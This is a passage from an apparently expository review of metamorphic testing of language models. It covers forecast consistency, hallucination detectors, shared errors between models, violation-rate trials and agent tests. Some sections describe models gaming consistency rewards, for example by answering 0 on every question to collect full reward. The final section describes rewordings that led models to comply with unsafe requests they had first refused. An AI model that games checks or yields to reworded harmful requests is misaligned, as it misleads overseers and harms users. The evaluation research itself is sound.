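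Consistency can therefore correlate with accuracy among existing models without causing it. This matters most when a developer starts to train a model on the checks. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that developers should do this, because many of a model's failures show up only when someone compares the model's answers across different inputs. Paleka and colleagues warned that a model might learn to satisfy the checks without becoming more accurate.

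Early attempts to improve consistency without training had narrow effects. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asked GPT-4o-mini several related questions and adjusted its answers to remove the trader's profit. The forecaster became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but neither its consistency on other checks nor its accuracy reliably improved.

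Training for accuracy has a similarly uneven effect on consistency. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, trained a small model on the outcomes of about 52,000 questions from the news, with no reward for consistency. They tested it on Paleka and colleagues' questions about events up to 2028. The average inconsistency score fell by 15%, but the inconsistency score for negation rose by 46%.

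The most direct evidence comes from *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model to read GPT-5.1's forecasts and reasoning for a group of related questions, then revise the forecasts. The training rewarded accuracy, penalised inconsistency, and discouraged large departures from the original forecasts. On 1,587 new questions, they compared this model with versions of it that lacked one component and with simpler methods. In the table, sum violations occur when the probabilities of all possible outcomes don't add up to 100%, and order violations occur when a narrower event gets a higher probability than a broader one that includes it. Negative figures are improvements over GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

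| Method | Brier score | Sum violations | Order violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full training | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Training without the consistency penalty | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Training without GPT-5.1's reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Smallest adjustment that makes the forecasts consistent | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Telling GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

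The consistency penalty made the forecasts more consistent but no more accurate. The Brier score was slightly better without it, though the difference could easily be due to chance. The gain in accuracy depended much more on reading the reasoning. The forecasts in the last row are the clearest warning for an auditor, because they passed every check but were less accurate than the inconsistent ones they replaced.

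A cruder form of consistency training can make a model much worse. Some researchers have a model answer the same question many times and reward it for giving the most common answer, whether or not it is correct. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) found that after extended training the reward suddenly rose while accuracy on new questions collapsed. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a small model trained on science questions that correctly calculated how much sucrose a solution needed, 68.4 grams, but then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

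The same kind of reward can also improve a model. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) cites a case in which it raised a model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 66.4% to 85.2%, counting the most common of 64 answers as the model's answer. According to the study, wrong majority answers do little harm if they push the model in unrelated directions, because the effects average out over many training questions, but errors that push in the same direction do not average out, however many questions the developer adds.

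An auditor usually can't tell whether a developer has trained a model on published checks. A low violation rate on those checks is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than the correlations from models that weren't trained on them suggest. Paleka and colleagues propose that an adversary generate new checks during training, choosing those the model is likely to fail. An auditor could do the same when testing, using relations the developer hasn't seen.

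## 2023 to 2026: detecting false statements from a model's own answers

Language models sometimes hallucinate, meaning they state invented facts, such as a court case that never took place. When no reference text covers the question, an auditor can look for signs of hallucination in the model's own answers, much as auditors check forecasts for probabilities that contradict each other.

### Asking the same question again

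The simplest relation leaves the input unchanged. If a model gets the same question twice, its answers should agree on the facts. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) used this relation to detect false statements. They reasoned that a model trained on many texts about Lionel Messi will describe him as a footballer every time, but if it has no information about a John Smith, it may describe him as a carpenter in one answer and a lawyer in the next.

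SelfCheckGPT takes a model's first answer to a question and collects 20 more. A language model then judges whether each of those 20 answers supports each sentence in the first. A sentence gets 0 for each answer that supports it, 1 for each that doesn't, and 0.5 for each unclear judgment, and its final score is the average. If 15 of the 20 answers don't support "Smith was born in Leeds" and the other 5 do, the sentence scores 0.75, which suggests that the tested model invented it.

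Manakul and his co-authors had GPT-3, a model since superseded, write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 sentences partly or wholly false. The researchers then measured the share of flagged sentences that were false, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds for flagging. SelfCheckGPT reached 93%, compared with 81% to 88% for methods using GPT-3's token probabilities and an expected 73% for random flagging. SelfCheckGPT reached 53%, compared with 30% for random flagging, on the harder task of finding wholly false sentences in passages that were not entirely invented.

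The method needs only text, so it works with black-box access, but it can't detect an error that the model repeats. For example, one model kept answering with the popular myth that people use about 10% of their brains, and SelfCheckGPT gave that answer a score of only 0.2.

### Asking the model to judge its own answer

That example comes from *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a method called MetaQA to catch such errors. Suppose a user asks which planet has the shortest day. The correct answer is Jupiter, but the model answers, "Saturn has the shortest day of any planet." MetaQA has the model write several statements that mean the same as this answer and several that mean the opposite. The model then judges, in separate requests, whether each statement is true.

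| Statement | Compared with the answer | Model's verdict | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planet with the shortest day is Saturn | Same meaning | Yes | 0 |
| No planet has a shorter day than Saturn | Same meaning | No | 1 |
| Saturn does not have the shortest day of any planet | Opposite | Yes | 1 |
| At least one planet has a shorter day than Saturn | Opposite | Not sure | 0.5 |

A verdict that contradicts the original answer scores 1, and "not sure" scores 0.5. The average here is 0.625, above the usual threshold of 0.5, so MetaQA flags the answer.

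On the brain question, the model rejected every rewording of its own claim and accepted most of the opposites, for a score of 0.75. It repeated the myth when answering but rejected it when judging. The score would have been higher, but one of the "opposites" the model wrote, that 90% of the brain is typically unused, restates the myth. Mistakes like this can hide a false answer or make a correct one look false.

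Yang and colleagues tested MetaQA on 1,582 questions: 817 about common misconceptions, 610 that require combining several facts, and 155 about facts that may change. They used GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, all now superseded. In the table, precision is the share of flagged answers that were false, and recall is the share of false answers that the method flagged. Both are averages over the three sets of questions.

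| Model tested | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MetaQA | 69.9% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4o | SelfCheckGPT | 62.5% | 30.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | MetaQA | 61.5% | 68.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | SelfCheckGPT | 65.4% | 37.7% |

MetaQA caught many more false answers than SelfCheckGPT did, but it missed half of GPT-4o's false answers, and three in ten of its warnings about GPT-4o were false alarms. The comparison may be unfair to SelfCheckGPT, which relies on variation between answers. Manakul and his co-authors sampled answers at a temperature of 1.0, while Yang and colleagues report using 0.1 for all models in all experiments.

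The study's main measure is the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is hard to interpret without knowing how many answers were false. GPT-3.5 gave wrong answers to 55% of the questions that combine facts. Flagging every answer to those questions as false would therefore have scored 0.71, and MetaQA scored 0.72.

With GPT-4o, MetaQA also used about 15 times as many tokens as answering the question once. It worked best at low temperatures, which customers can't set on GPT-6 Astra.

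### Deriving questions from known facts

MetaQA compares a model's answers only with each other, whereas *Drowzee* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from about 1.6 million facts in Wikipedia and its companion database, Wikidata. Each fact links two things by a relation, as in "Kyoto is located in Japan". Drowzee uses rules of logic to turn these facts into new questions with known answers.

| Rule | Known facts | Question | Correct answer |
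|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | Kyoto is in Japan | Is it true that Kyoto is not in Japan? | No |
| Symmetry | Haruki Murakami is a different person from Haruki Uemura | Is Uemura a different person from Murakami? | Yes |
| Inversion | Richard Brautigan influenced Murakami | Did Murakami draw influence from Brautigan? | Yes |
| Transitivity | Gion is in Kyoto, and Kyoto is in Japan | Is Gion in Japan? | Yes |

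Drowzee also chains these rules to make harder questions. One question was whether the Russian general Dmitry Karbyshev and the physicist Louis Bernacchi had taken part in the same war. Both served in the First World War, and Llama 2 7B correctly answered yes. But it gave Karbyshev's year of birth as 1960 and stated that he fought in Chechnya, although he died in 1945. To catch such errors, Drowzee prompts the model to list the facts behind its answer and compares them with the known facts.

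The tool therefore depends on a fact base, which serves as its test oracle, and uses relations to extend that oracle to new questions. It can catch a falsehood that a model repeats every time, but only on subjects the fact base covers, and an outdated entry could cause a false alarm.

Li and colleagues tested six models, all now superseded, on 7,200 questions and counted refusals as correct. GPT-4 hallucinated in 24.7% of its responses, GPT-3.5 in 42.1%, and the worst of the six in 59.8%. These rates are for questions meant to require reasoning, so they don't show how often ordinary users would have seen a false statement.

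On a small sample of 100 cases that people had already checked, Drowzee classified every response correctly, and FActScore, an earlier method that looks up individual claims, got 97% right. Drowzee flags a response if the facts the model lists overlap too little with those in the fact base, so a model that reached the right answer through other true facts could fail.

### Testing small claims against documents

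Many companies connect a language model to their own documents. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The model's answer can still contradict the passages or add something they don't contain.

Sok, Luz and Haddam's *MetaRAG* (2025) adapted MetaQA to systems that answer from retrieved passages. MetaRAG splits an answer into small claims and writes two to five rewordings of each claim and an equal number of opposites. A language model then decides whether the retrieved passages support each version. The scoring is the same as in MetaQA, except that the whole answer gets the score of its worst claim. If four claims score 0 and one scores 0.9, the average would be 0.18, which looks harmless, but MetaRAG gives the answer 0.9.

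In one MetaRAG example, a chatbot tells a user that ibuprofen is "safe throughout pregnancy", although the retrieved passage warns against it in the third trimester. MetaRAG flags the claim because the passage contradicts it and supports its opposite. It would do so even if the chatbot firmly repeated the claim from memory, provided that the judging model relied on the passage.

Sok and colleagues tested MetaRAG on 67 chatbot answers drawn from 23 internal company documents. Human annotators had marked 31 of them as hallucinated. The four best set-ups reached average F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94 over five runs, whereas flagging every answer would have given 0.63. These set-ups used versions of GPT-4.1, some with Claude Sonnet 4, and all of these models have since been superseded. The researchers picked the four from 26 set-ups by their results on the same 67 answers, so the scores are probably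 too high.

MetaRAG treats the retrieved passages as true, so an answer that repeats an error in them will pass. It needs access to those passages, though not to the model's internals. Someone testing a bank's chatbot from outside may see only the final answer, in which case they can't use MetaRAG.

### Stable false beliefs

A model can give a false answer and stay consistent with it under every rewording. If the model in the planet example had accepted both statements about Saturn and rejected both opposites, MetaQA would have scored its answer 0, the same as a correct answer.

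In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a simpler form of this problem. They called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further answers to the same question were all wrong and meant the same thing. Among nine Qwen and Llama models, all now superseded, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Repeating a question could therefore reveal a smaller share of the larger models' errors.

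The researchers then measured how often a detector rates a false answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A method based on disagreement between repeated answers scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between answers, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. A method that asked the model whether its own answer was true, and read the probability of "true", scored 0.53 to 0.75 on self-consistent errors. This may be why MetaQA catches some errors that comparing repeated answers misses.

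More recent evidence suggests that stable errors are common on hard questions. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, collected 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions, sampling each question 50 times per run. On the science questions, the samples largely agreed in 77% of the results, and 48% of those were wrong, so more than a third of the science results were both consistent and wrong. A smaller check on Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 found the same overconfidence.

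### A second model as judge

A different model may not share the error. Tan and colleagues reported that when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, the larger Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. They also trained a detector on the internal activations of a second model as it read the first model's answers. An auditor with black-box access to the first model could do this by using an open-weight model as the second, but would need answers already marked right or wrong to train the detector.

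Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, needed only the text of a model's answers to detect false statements. They found that existing methods already extract nearly all the useful information from one model's repeated answers. Comparing those answers with a second model's improved detection, in some cases even when the second model was weaker. To save money, they suggest consulting the second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately well. But this accepts highly consistent answers unchecked, so it misses stable false beliefs. An auditor looking for such beliefs should send the highly consistent answers to the second model too.

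Other studies give less reason for confidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The 87% is compatible with Tan and colleagues' 9.6% because it leaves out models that answered correctly, and because multiple-choice questions have only a few wrong options.

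A model chosen from another company may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tend to make more similar errors. In one comparison, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much shared errors weaken a second opinion. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that two models accept, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is

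p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and the other accepts 5%. If their errors were independent, they would accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time, and disagreement would expose 90% of the better model's errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.25, as Gorbett and colleagues report for models' written verdicts, they would accept the same false claim about 2.1% of the time, and disagreement would expose 57% of the better model's errors.

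An auditor can find some of these shared errors without labels by giving both models pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. In tests of 15 open-weight models, between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in written verdicts took this form. In the rest, at least one model accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so its verdicts were consistent. If both models do this, there is no contradiction within or between their verdicts, so an auditor needs outside evidence to find the error.

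## 2023 to 2026: large trials of relations on language models

The survey by Zheng and colleagues covers 93 studies up to April 2026. Of these, 70 tested language models, 34 used language models to do some of the testing, and 11 did both. Many dealt with a single problem, such as hallucination or bias. A few applied a wide range of relations to ordinary language tasks, and these give a better idea of how often models violate the relations and how many violations are real faults.

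In *METAL*, an early attempt, Hyun, Guo and Babar (2023) tested GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM and a small version of Llama 2 on six tasks, including rating sentiment, sorting news stories and writing summaries. They changed the inputs in 13 ways, from swapping letters to replacing whole sentences. Llama 2's summaries broke the relations in 99% of tests.

But some of the follow-up inputs were nonsense. In one, "What's really bad for the body but people keep doing it?" became "What's truly regretful for the dead body simply people go along set it?" Hyun and colleagues therefore scored each relation by multiplying its violation rate by a measure of how closely the altered text resembled the original. They didn't check by hand how many of the violations were faults.

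### Half a million tests

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) did make that check in a far larger trial, reported in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*. They went through 1,024 papers, left out those that tested only for bias, and kept the 44 that stated relations for language software. From these they extracted 191 different relations for 24 tasks, most of them invariance relations.

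They then implemented 36 of the relations and applied them to GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, an open model based on Mixtral. For each of four tasks, they drew 1,000 source inputs from a public dataset. They ran 561,267 tests in total and found the following violation rates.

| Task | What the model had to do | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | Answer a question from a passage | 12% |
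| Inference | Say whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | 17% |
| Sentiment | Score how positive a text is | 25% |
| Relation extraction | State how two people or things in a text are related | 32% |

Cho and colleagues used ordinary code to make the follow-up inputs for 15 of the relations, for example by adding a random sentence or imitating typing mistakes. The other 21 required some understanding of the text, so they had Hermes 2 make the change, with instructions such as "Paraphrase the following text". The task instructions were the same in the original and follow-up inputs.

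Comparing the outputs was easy for inference, where the model could give only three verdicts. Sentiment scores counted as the same if they differed by no more than 0.1. For free text, Cho and colleagues used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning. They measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction. The software treated two answers as equivalent if they scored at least 0.8, and as different if they scored 0.4 or less. Two answers that scored 0.6 would therefore violate both a relation that required the same answer and one that required a different answer.

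In *LLMORPH*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) give an example from the software they built for the trial. GPT-4o received the passage "The area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque" and a question about which geological features glaciers form. It had to answer from the passage alone, or write "unknown" if it could not. GPT-4o wrote "unknown" at first, but wrote "cirque" when the software put random spaces into the input.

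"Unknown" is the right answer because the passage doesn't say what glaciers form. A footnote gives a different reason, that cirques form glaciers and not the reverse, but this is wrong because glaciers carve cirques. The two answers cannot both be right, whatever the tester believes about cirques.

### Violation rates from 0 to 80%

The average violation rate over the 36 relations was 18%. GPT-4 had the lowest rate of the three models, at 14%, followed by Llama at 18% and Hermes at 21%. Rates varied much more across relations, from 0% to 80%, than across models.

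The relations at the bottom of the range were easy to satisfy. In one of them, a first sentence implies a second and the second implies a third. The model passes if it gives any verdict on the first and third except that they contradict each other, so a model that always answered "neither" would never fail.

The 80% figure came from relation extraction. Swapping two people whose relation runs one way, such as parent and child, should reverse the model's answer. Cho and colleagues suspect that the high rates in this task arose partly because a text can support several correct answers. But they also list this metamorphic relation as one that produced many violations and few false alarms, so it is unclear how reliable the 80% figure is.

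### Wrong answers that passed

Cho and colleagues used the correct answers supplied with the public datasets to see which source answers were wrong and whether the relations had detected those errors.

| | Relation satisfied | Relation violated |
|---|---|---|
| Source answer correct | about 53% | about 11% |
| Source answer wrong | about 27% | about 10% |

The figures add up to 101% because of rounding. The source answer was wrong in 37% of tests (27% + 10%). In about 73% of those (27/37), the model still satisfied the relation, so the test missed the error. Cho and colleagues explain that a model that gets the source input wrong often gets the follow-up input wrong in a similar way.

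The labels for relation extraction were unreliable. Under them, 87% of the source answers counted as wrong, probably because the dataset recorded only one relation where several were correct. A model that called David Bowie the singer of "Space Oddity" could be marked wrong because the label was "author". However, the result is worse without this task, since 72% to 88% of the wrong source answers in the other three tasks passed, with question answering at 88%.

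The 73% applies to one relation at a time. An auditor who tries several relations on each question will catch more wrong answers, provided the relations don't all miss the same ones.

In 11% of Cho and colleagues' tests, the source answer was correct but the relation was violated. They describe these cases as faults that testing with labels would miss. But most of the relations require the answer to stay the same, so a tester with labels could have used the source input's label to check the follow-up answer too. The relations added the new inputs. Some of the 11% were also false alarms.

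### Real violations and false alarms

To find out how many violations were real faults, Cho and colleagues picked three at random from each combination of model, task and relation and divided them among themselves to check. They judged 62% to be real. The paper gives the total checked as 937 in its introduction but 967 in its section on the manual check.

Most of the false alarms came from bad follow-up inputs. Hermes 2 was supposed to add a misspelling to "What is the capital of Chile?" and produced "What is the apitpul of Chile?", which a person might not understand either. Some relations require the answer to change, and for these the software sometimes altered the text too little to change it.

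Most of the remaining false alarms came from bad comparisons. In question answering, 31% of the false alarms occurred because the software treated "unknown" and a longer reply with the same meaning as different answers. In relation extraction, 24% occurred because the two answers differed but were both correct. For example, a model could answer "son" one time and "successor" the next when asked how Charles II was related to Charles I. Inference had no false alarms of this kind, since the software only had to compare labels.

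The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. The same kind of change can leave the correct output unchanged in one task but alter it in another. Replacing "tallest" with "highest" in a question about buildings should not change the answer, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may rightly raise the sentiment score.

Cho and colleagues conclude that language models cause no more false alarms than older language software did, but their comparison only weakly supports this. They list a range of false alarm rates for each of 15 earlier results, and only two of those ranges, both for translation, go above their own average of 38%.

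The 62% comes from a sample that gave every relation the same weight, however many violations it had produced, so it would be a mistake to multiply it by the 18% and conclude that the models really failed in 11% of tests. Suppose one relation produces 900 violations, of which 40% are real, and another produces 100, of which 90% are real. If the tester checks three from each, about 65% of the sample will be real on average. But only 360 + 90 = 450 of the 1,000 violations are real, which is 45%. To correct for this, the tester has to work out the share of real violations for each relation separately and weight it by that relation's number of violations.

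False alarms matter less to a developer who only wants to know whether a new version is worse than the last, because the false alarms from bad inputs will mostly stay the same if the tests do. Terragni advises developers to start with five to ten relations written for their own system and track the violation rate over time. An auditor who reports that a model fails 18% of the time can't ignore false alarms, because they inflate that figure.

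One remedy is to filter out follow-up inputs whose meaning has changed. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) counts a changed prediction as a failure only if the altered text passes a check that it still means the same as the original. The paper also compares this check with human judgement.

### Repeating the failed tests

A violation may also be due to chance. Cho and colleagues reran each of the 99,099 failed tests nine times with the same inputs. In 28% of these tests the relation failed all ten times, in 62% it failed at least six times, and in 8% it never failed again.

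Cho and colleagues conclude that chance is not a major concern, which seems too generous. More than a third of the violations appeared in half the runs or fewer, so those tests would be at least as likely to pass as to fail if an auditor ran them again. The team also repeated only the tests that had failed, so we don't know how many of the tests that passed would have failed on a second try.

One of the 36 relations makes no change to the input. The software sent the same input twice, and the relation still failed in 10% of tests. Paraphrasing the input gave a failure rate of 17%, and changing the capital letters gave 10%. The mix of tasks differed slightly between relations, so subtracting one rate from another gives only a rough result. Still, much of the average failure rate of 18% may have nothing to do with the changes to the input. Anyone who reports a violation rate for a language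 model should also report the rate for unchanged inputs.

A violation can also keep recurring without being real. Among the violations that Cho and colleagues had checked by hand, 21% of the real ones recurred all ten times, compared with 46% of the false alarms caused by bad follow-up inputs. These false alarms can persist because a garbled question stays garbled each time the test is repeated. False alarms caused by bad comparisons recurred less consistently because they depended on how the model worded its answer. Repeating a test can rule out chance, but a person still has to read the inputs to catch bad ones.

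### When a language model writes the tests

Hermes 2 was both a tester and one of the models under test. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that this might have biased the results. The published version of LLMORPH uses the model under test to rewrite the inputs unless the user chooses another model.

Suppose a model always interprets "biweekly" as twice a week. The tester asks it to paraphrase a question about a contract with biweekly payments, and it writes "payments twice a week". It then answers both versions the same way and passes the test. If the contract meant every two weeks, both answers are wrong. Another model might have paraphrased the term as "every two weeks" and exposed the mistake.

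Hyun and colleagues had each of their three models write tests for itself and for the other two. The table gives the tests' average score, which is the violation rate multiplied by the quality of the altered text.

| Model tested | Tests written by ordinary code | By PaLM | By GPT-3.5 | By Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
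| Llama 2 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.12 |

PaLM and Llama 2 did worst at testing themselves, but GPT-3.5's own tests were the most effective ones against it. PaLM's tests were also weak against GPT-3.5, so part of its low score may come from poor rewriting. Three old models are too few to show whether models generally test themselves poorly, but an auditor can easily reduce the risk by using a different model to write the tests. Zheng and colleagues recommend using models from different families to write the tests, answer them and judge the answers. Some risk remains because models from different companies share some errors too.

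Language models can also propose relations, which used to take an expert. In an early trial that Zheng and colleagues describe, Luu, Liu and Chen asked ChatGPT for relations for nine systems. Some were correct, including some for systems that nobody had tested this way before, but many were vague or wrong. A later study of 37 systems found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced valid relations that human testers had overlooked, and others that were plausible but false.

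Better prompts help models find relations. A method called SVPrompt-MR gave the model some background on metamorphic testing and had it check its own suggestions, which experts then reviewed. For a program used in the safety design of cooling systems, this method found all 44 relations that experts had identified and 24 more. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) uses one model to draft relations from the specification and a stronger one to revise them. Other researchers have had models derive relations from traffic rules and tax law.

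These are mostly tests of conventional software, where a relation is either valid or not and a specification can settle the question. Language models often have no specification. Zheng and colleagues warn that the difficulty may move from thinking of relations to checking them. In the 2014 experiment with students, the trainers could reject most of the invalid relations in under a minute each. A model can produce hundreds of candidates in that time, and an auditor who uses them unchecked cannot defend a violation that the developer disputes.

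### Do newer models still fail?

Cho and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024. No trial of the same breadth seems to exist for the leading models of late 2026, so the 18% can't be taken as a rate for current systems. The newer studies are smaller or cover a single kind of task.

*Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash with 50 messages to classify by sentiment and 50 yes-or-no questions. The researchers made most of the changes to these inputs by hand. On the questions, the models satisfied the relations in 60% to 88% of tests, and in 64% to 98% when they were also given a passage with the relevant facts. In one clear failure, Gemini said that the US Military Academy would reject an applicant with multiple sclerosis, but changed its answer when two letters in "sclerosis" were swapped.

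Other failures look more like faults in the test. GPT-4o said that Orange County requires aeroplanes to be quiet, but not that it requires them to be silent, which is a different requirement. The models rated "The traffic is heavy" as negative and "She thinks the traffic is heavy" as neutral, and Racharak and colleagues suggest that this might be gender stereotyping. But the second sentence reports somebody's opinion, which could explain the change. The obvious control would be "He thinks the traffic is heavy".

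The negation relation had the lowest pass rates on the questions, and its validity is doubtful. The change is defined to reverse the answer, but in the example "common" becomes "not uncommon", which means much the same.

In *LGMT*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent such mistakes by changing the logical form of a problem instead of its words. They start with premises and a conclusion written as formulas, apply a law of logic that cannot change their meaning, and translate the result into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird", and the same conclusions must follow from both.

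Replacing a word can change the correct verdict. "I own a car" follows from "My car has four wheels", but not from "My vehicle has four wheels", so a model should change its verdict. With the formulas, errors can enter only in the translation into English, and a check of sampled violations suggested that few were false alarms. The researchers built 76,298 possible tests from 20 relations and ran 3,091 of them on six models. Showing the models worked examples with step-by-step reasoning reduced the violations but did not eliminate them. The method works only for problems that somebody can write as formulas, which excludes most of what people ask a chatbot.

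Larger models do not always give more stable answers. In *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI*, de Zarzà, de Curtò and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models 19 science problems in eight versions each, one of them unchanged. They scored how closely each solution resembled a reference solution, and called an answer stable if this score changed by less than 0.05. Qwen3-30B-A3B was the most stable, at 79.6%, compared with 69.7% for Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model from the same family.

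With 19 problems, each of these percentages rests on only 152 comparisons. One of the eight versions added a contrasting scenario, which the researchers did not regard as strictly preserving the meaning. Stability also does not measure the quality of the answers. Hermes-4-70B's solutions resembled the reference more closely than Qwen3-30B-A3B's, with an average score of 0.67 against 0.51, but only 50.7% of Hermes-4-70B's answers were stable.

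The most encouraging results come from programming. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tested how well GPT-5.4 and the small open model GPT-OSS-20B judged whether programmers' tools had restructured code correctly. Six kinds of harmless change, such as an added comment or an extra import, made little difference to their performance. Added comments caused GPT-5.4 no errors, but extra local variables caused several. According to the paper, this stability doesn't rule out that the models had seen the benchmark in training.

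### Tests of agents

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as by searching a database or booking a flight. (Despite its title, the study by de Zarzà and colleagues tested models that only wrote solutions.) Comparing only what an agent writes can miss errors in what it does, such as booking the wrong flight.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) compares the results of an agent's actions. If two descriptions of a task should have the same result, such as a booked meeting, the system the agent acts on must be in the same state after both. The agent may take different steps and write different messages along the way.

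Suppose an auditor has a copy of an airline's booking system. The auditor gives the agent a customer's request to change a flight, records the final state of the database, restores the original data, and repeats the request in different words. If the customer ends up with a different ticket the second time, the agent has violated the relation. The auditor doesn't need to know which ticket was correct. By contrast, τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service tasks used in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), compares the final database with a specified target.

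This avoids the embedding model and its thresholds but can still raise false alarms. If the customer asks for "an earlier flight" and there are two, either is a correct choice. The auditor has to make the request specific enough to allow only one result, or check only that the new flight leaves earlier. Identical final states can also hide important differences. An agent that charges the customer twice and refunds one payment may leave the same balance as one that charges once, so the auditor should also compare the logs of actions.

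Zheng and colleagues describe a test for simulated robots that catches inefficient plans. If a slightly altered scene leads the robot to a more efficient way of doing the same job, its original plan was not the best one. AgentAssay, a tool for testing agents, allows for chance by returning "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail". Terragni suggests that, under suitable conditions, changing the order in which several agents take turns should not change the final answer.

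Little of this work exists so far, and most studies test single prompts. It also requires the auditor to have more access. An auditor who can only chat with a bank's agent can see its claim that a payment went through, but needs access to an account to check whether it did.

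## 2023 to 2026: testing refusals, flattery and behaviour under observation

Most of the relations described so far catch mistakes. Auditors can also use relations to test whether a model can be talked into helping with a dangerous request, agrees with whatever the user believes, omits the real influence on its answer from its explanation, or acts differently when a conversation looks like a test. But the innocent explanations for a violation differ in each case and are often harder to rule out than they are for mistakes.

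### Refusals that should survive rewording

If a model refuses a dangerous request, it should also refuse the same request when it is reworded. This is an invariance relation in which the output has only two values, "refused" and "complied".

Xing, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *Safety Evaluation for Large Language Models with Metamorphic Testing*, built such tests from 11,911 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They defined seven relations, each of which transforms the questions differently. Eleven models answered the original and transformed questions in eight categories per language, giving 1,408 combinations of model, version, category and language. They report that the transformed questions exposed subtle weaknesses. Multiple-choice answers are easy to compare, but a model might pick the safe option from a list and still fail to refuse an unsafe request, or the reverse.

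Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026), in *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, tested written replies against the developers' own standards. They began with the system cards of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both since superseded. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's tested abilities, risks and expected behaviour. Software picked out 178 candidate statements from the sections on self-harm, violence and bias, and three researchers judged 56 of them to be safety claims about the model.

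Only 29 of the 56 claims could be tested by sending prompts: 20 of Anthropic's 31 and 9 of OpenAI's 25. Most of the others described something outsiders cannot observe or an evaluation they cannot repeat. Six were about a single component, such as a filter, in isolation.

The researchers took their test inputs from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of 440 unsafe requests, and kept the 97 that dealt with the same three subjects. Although the subjects matched, only 17 of the 29 testable claims had at least one request relevant to what the claim stated. A refusal test also doesn't suit every claim. For example, one system card states that models will "occasionally comply with extreme misuse attempts", so a model that complies is behaving as described. The researchers judged that a refusal test suited 11 claims, and the 97 requests covered nine of these.

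Software then reworded the requests in seven ways. It replaced words with near-synonyms, inserted or removed an adjective or adverb, switched between first and third person, paraphrased the whole request, or named a different group of people. It could apply several changes in a row. Automatic checks removed versions that were ungrammatical, unnatural or too far from the original, leaving 1,836.

Both models refused more than 95% of the original requests. Three automatic classifiers voted on whether each reply was a refusal. They flagged 312 cases in which a model refused the original request but complied with a reworded version, 126 for Claude and 186 for GPT-5.5. Three researchers then read all 312 cases.

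| What the researchers concluded | Cases |
|---|---|
| The rewording had removed or changed the harmful intent | 159 |
| No agreement on whether the intent had survived | 18 |
| The model had not really complied | 94 |
| Unclear or disputed whether the model had complied | 22 |
| The intent had survived and the model had complied | 19 |

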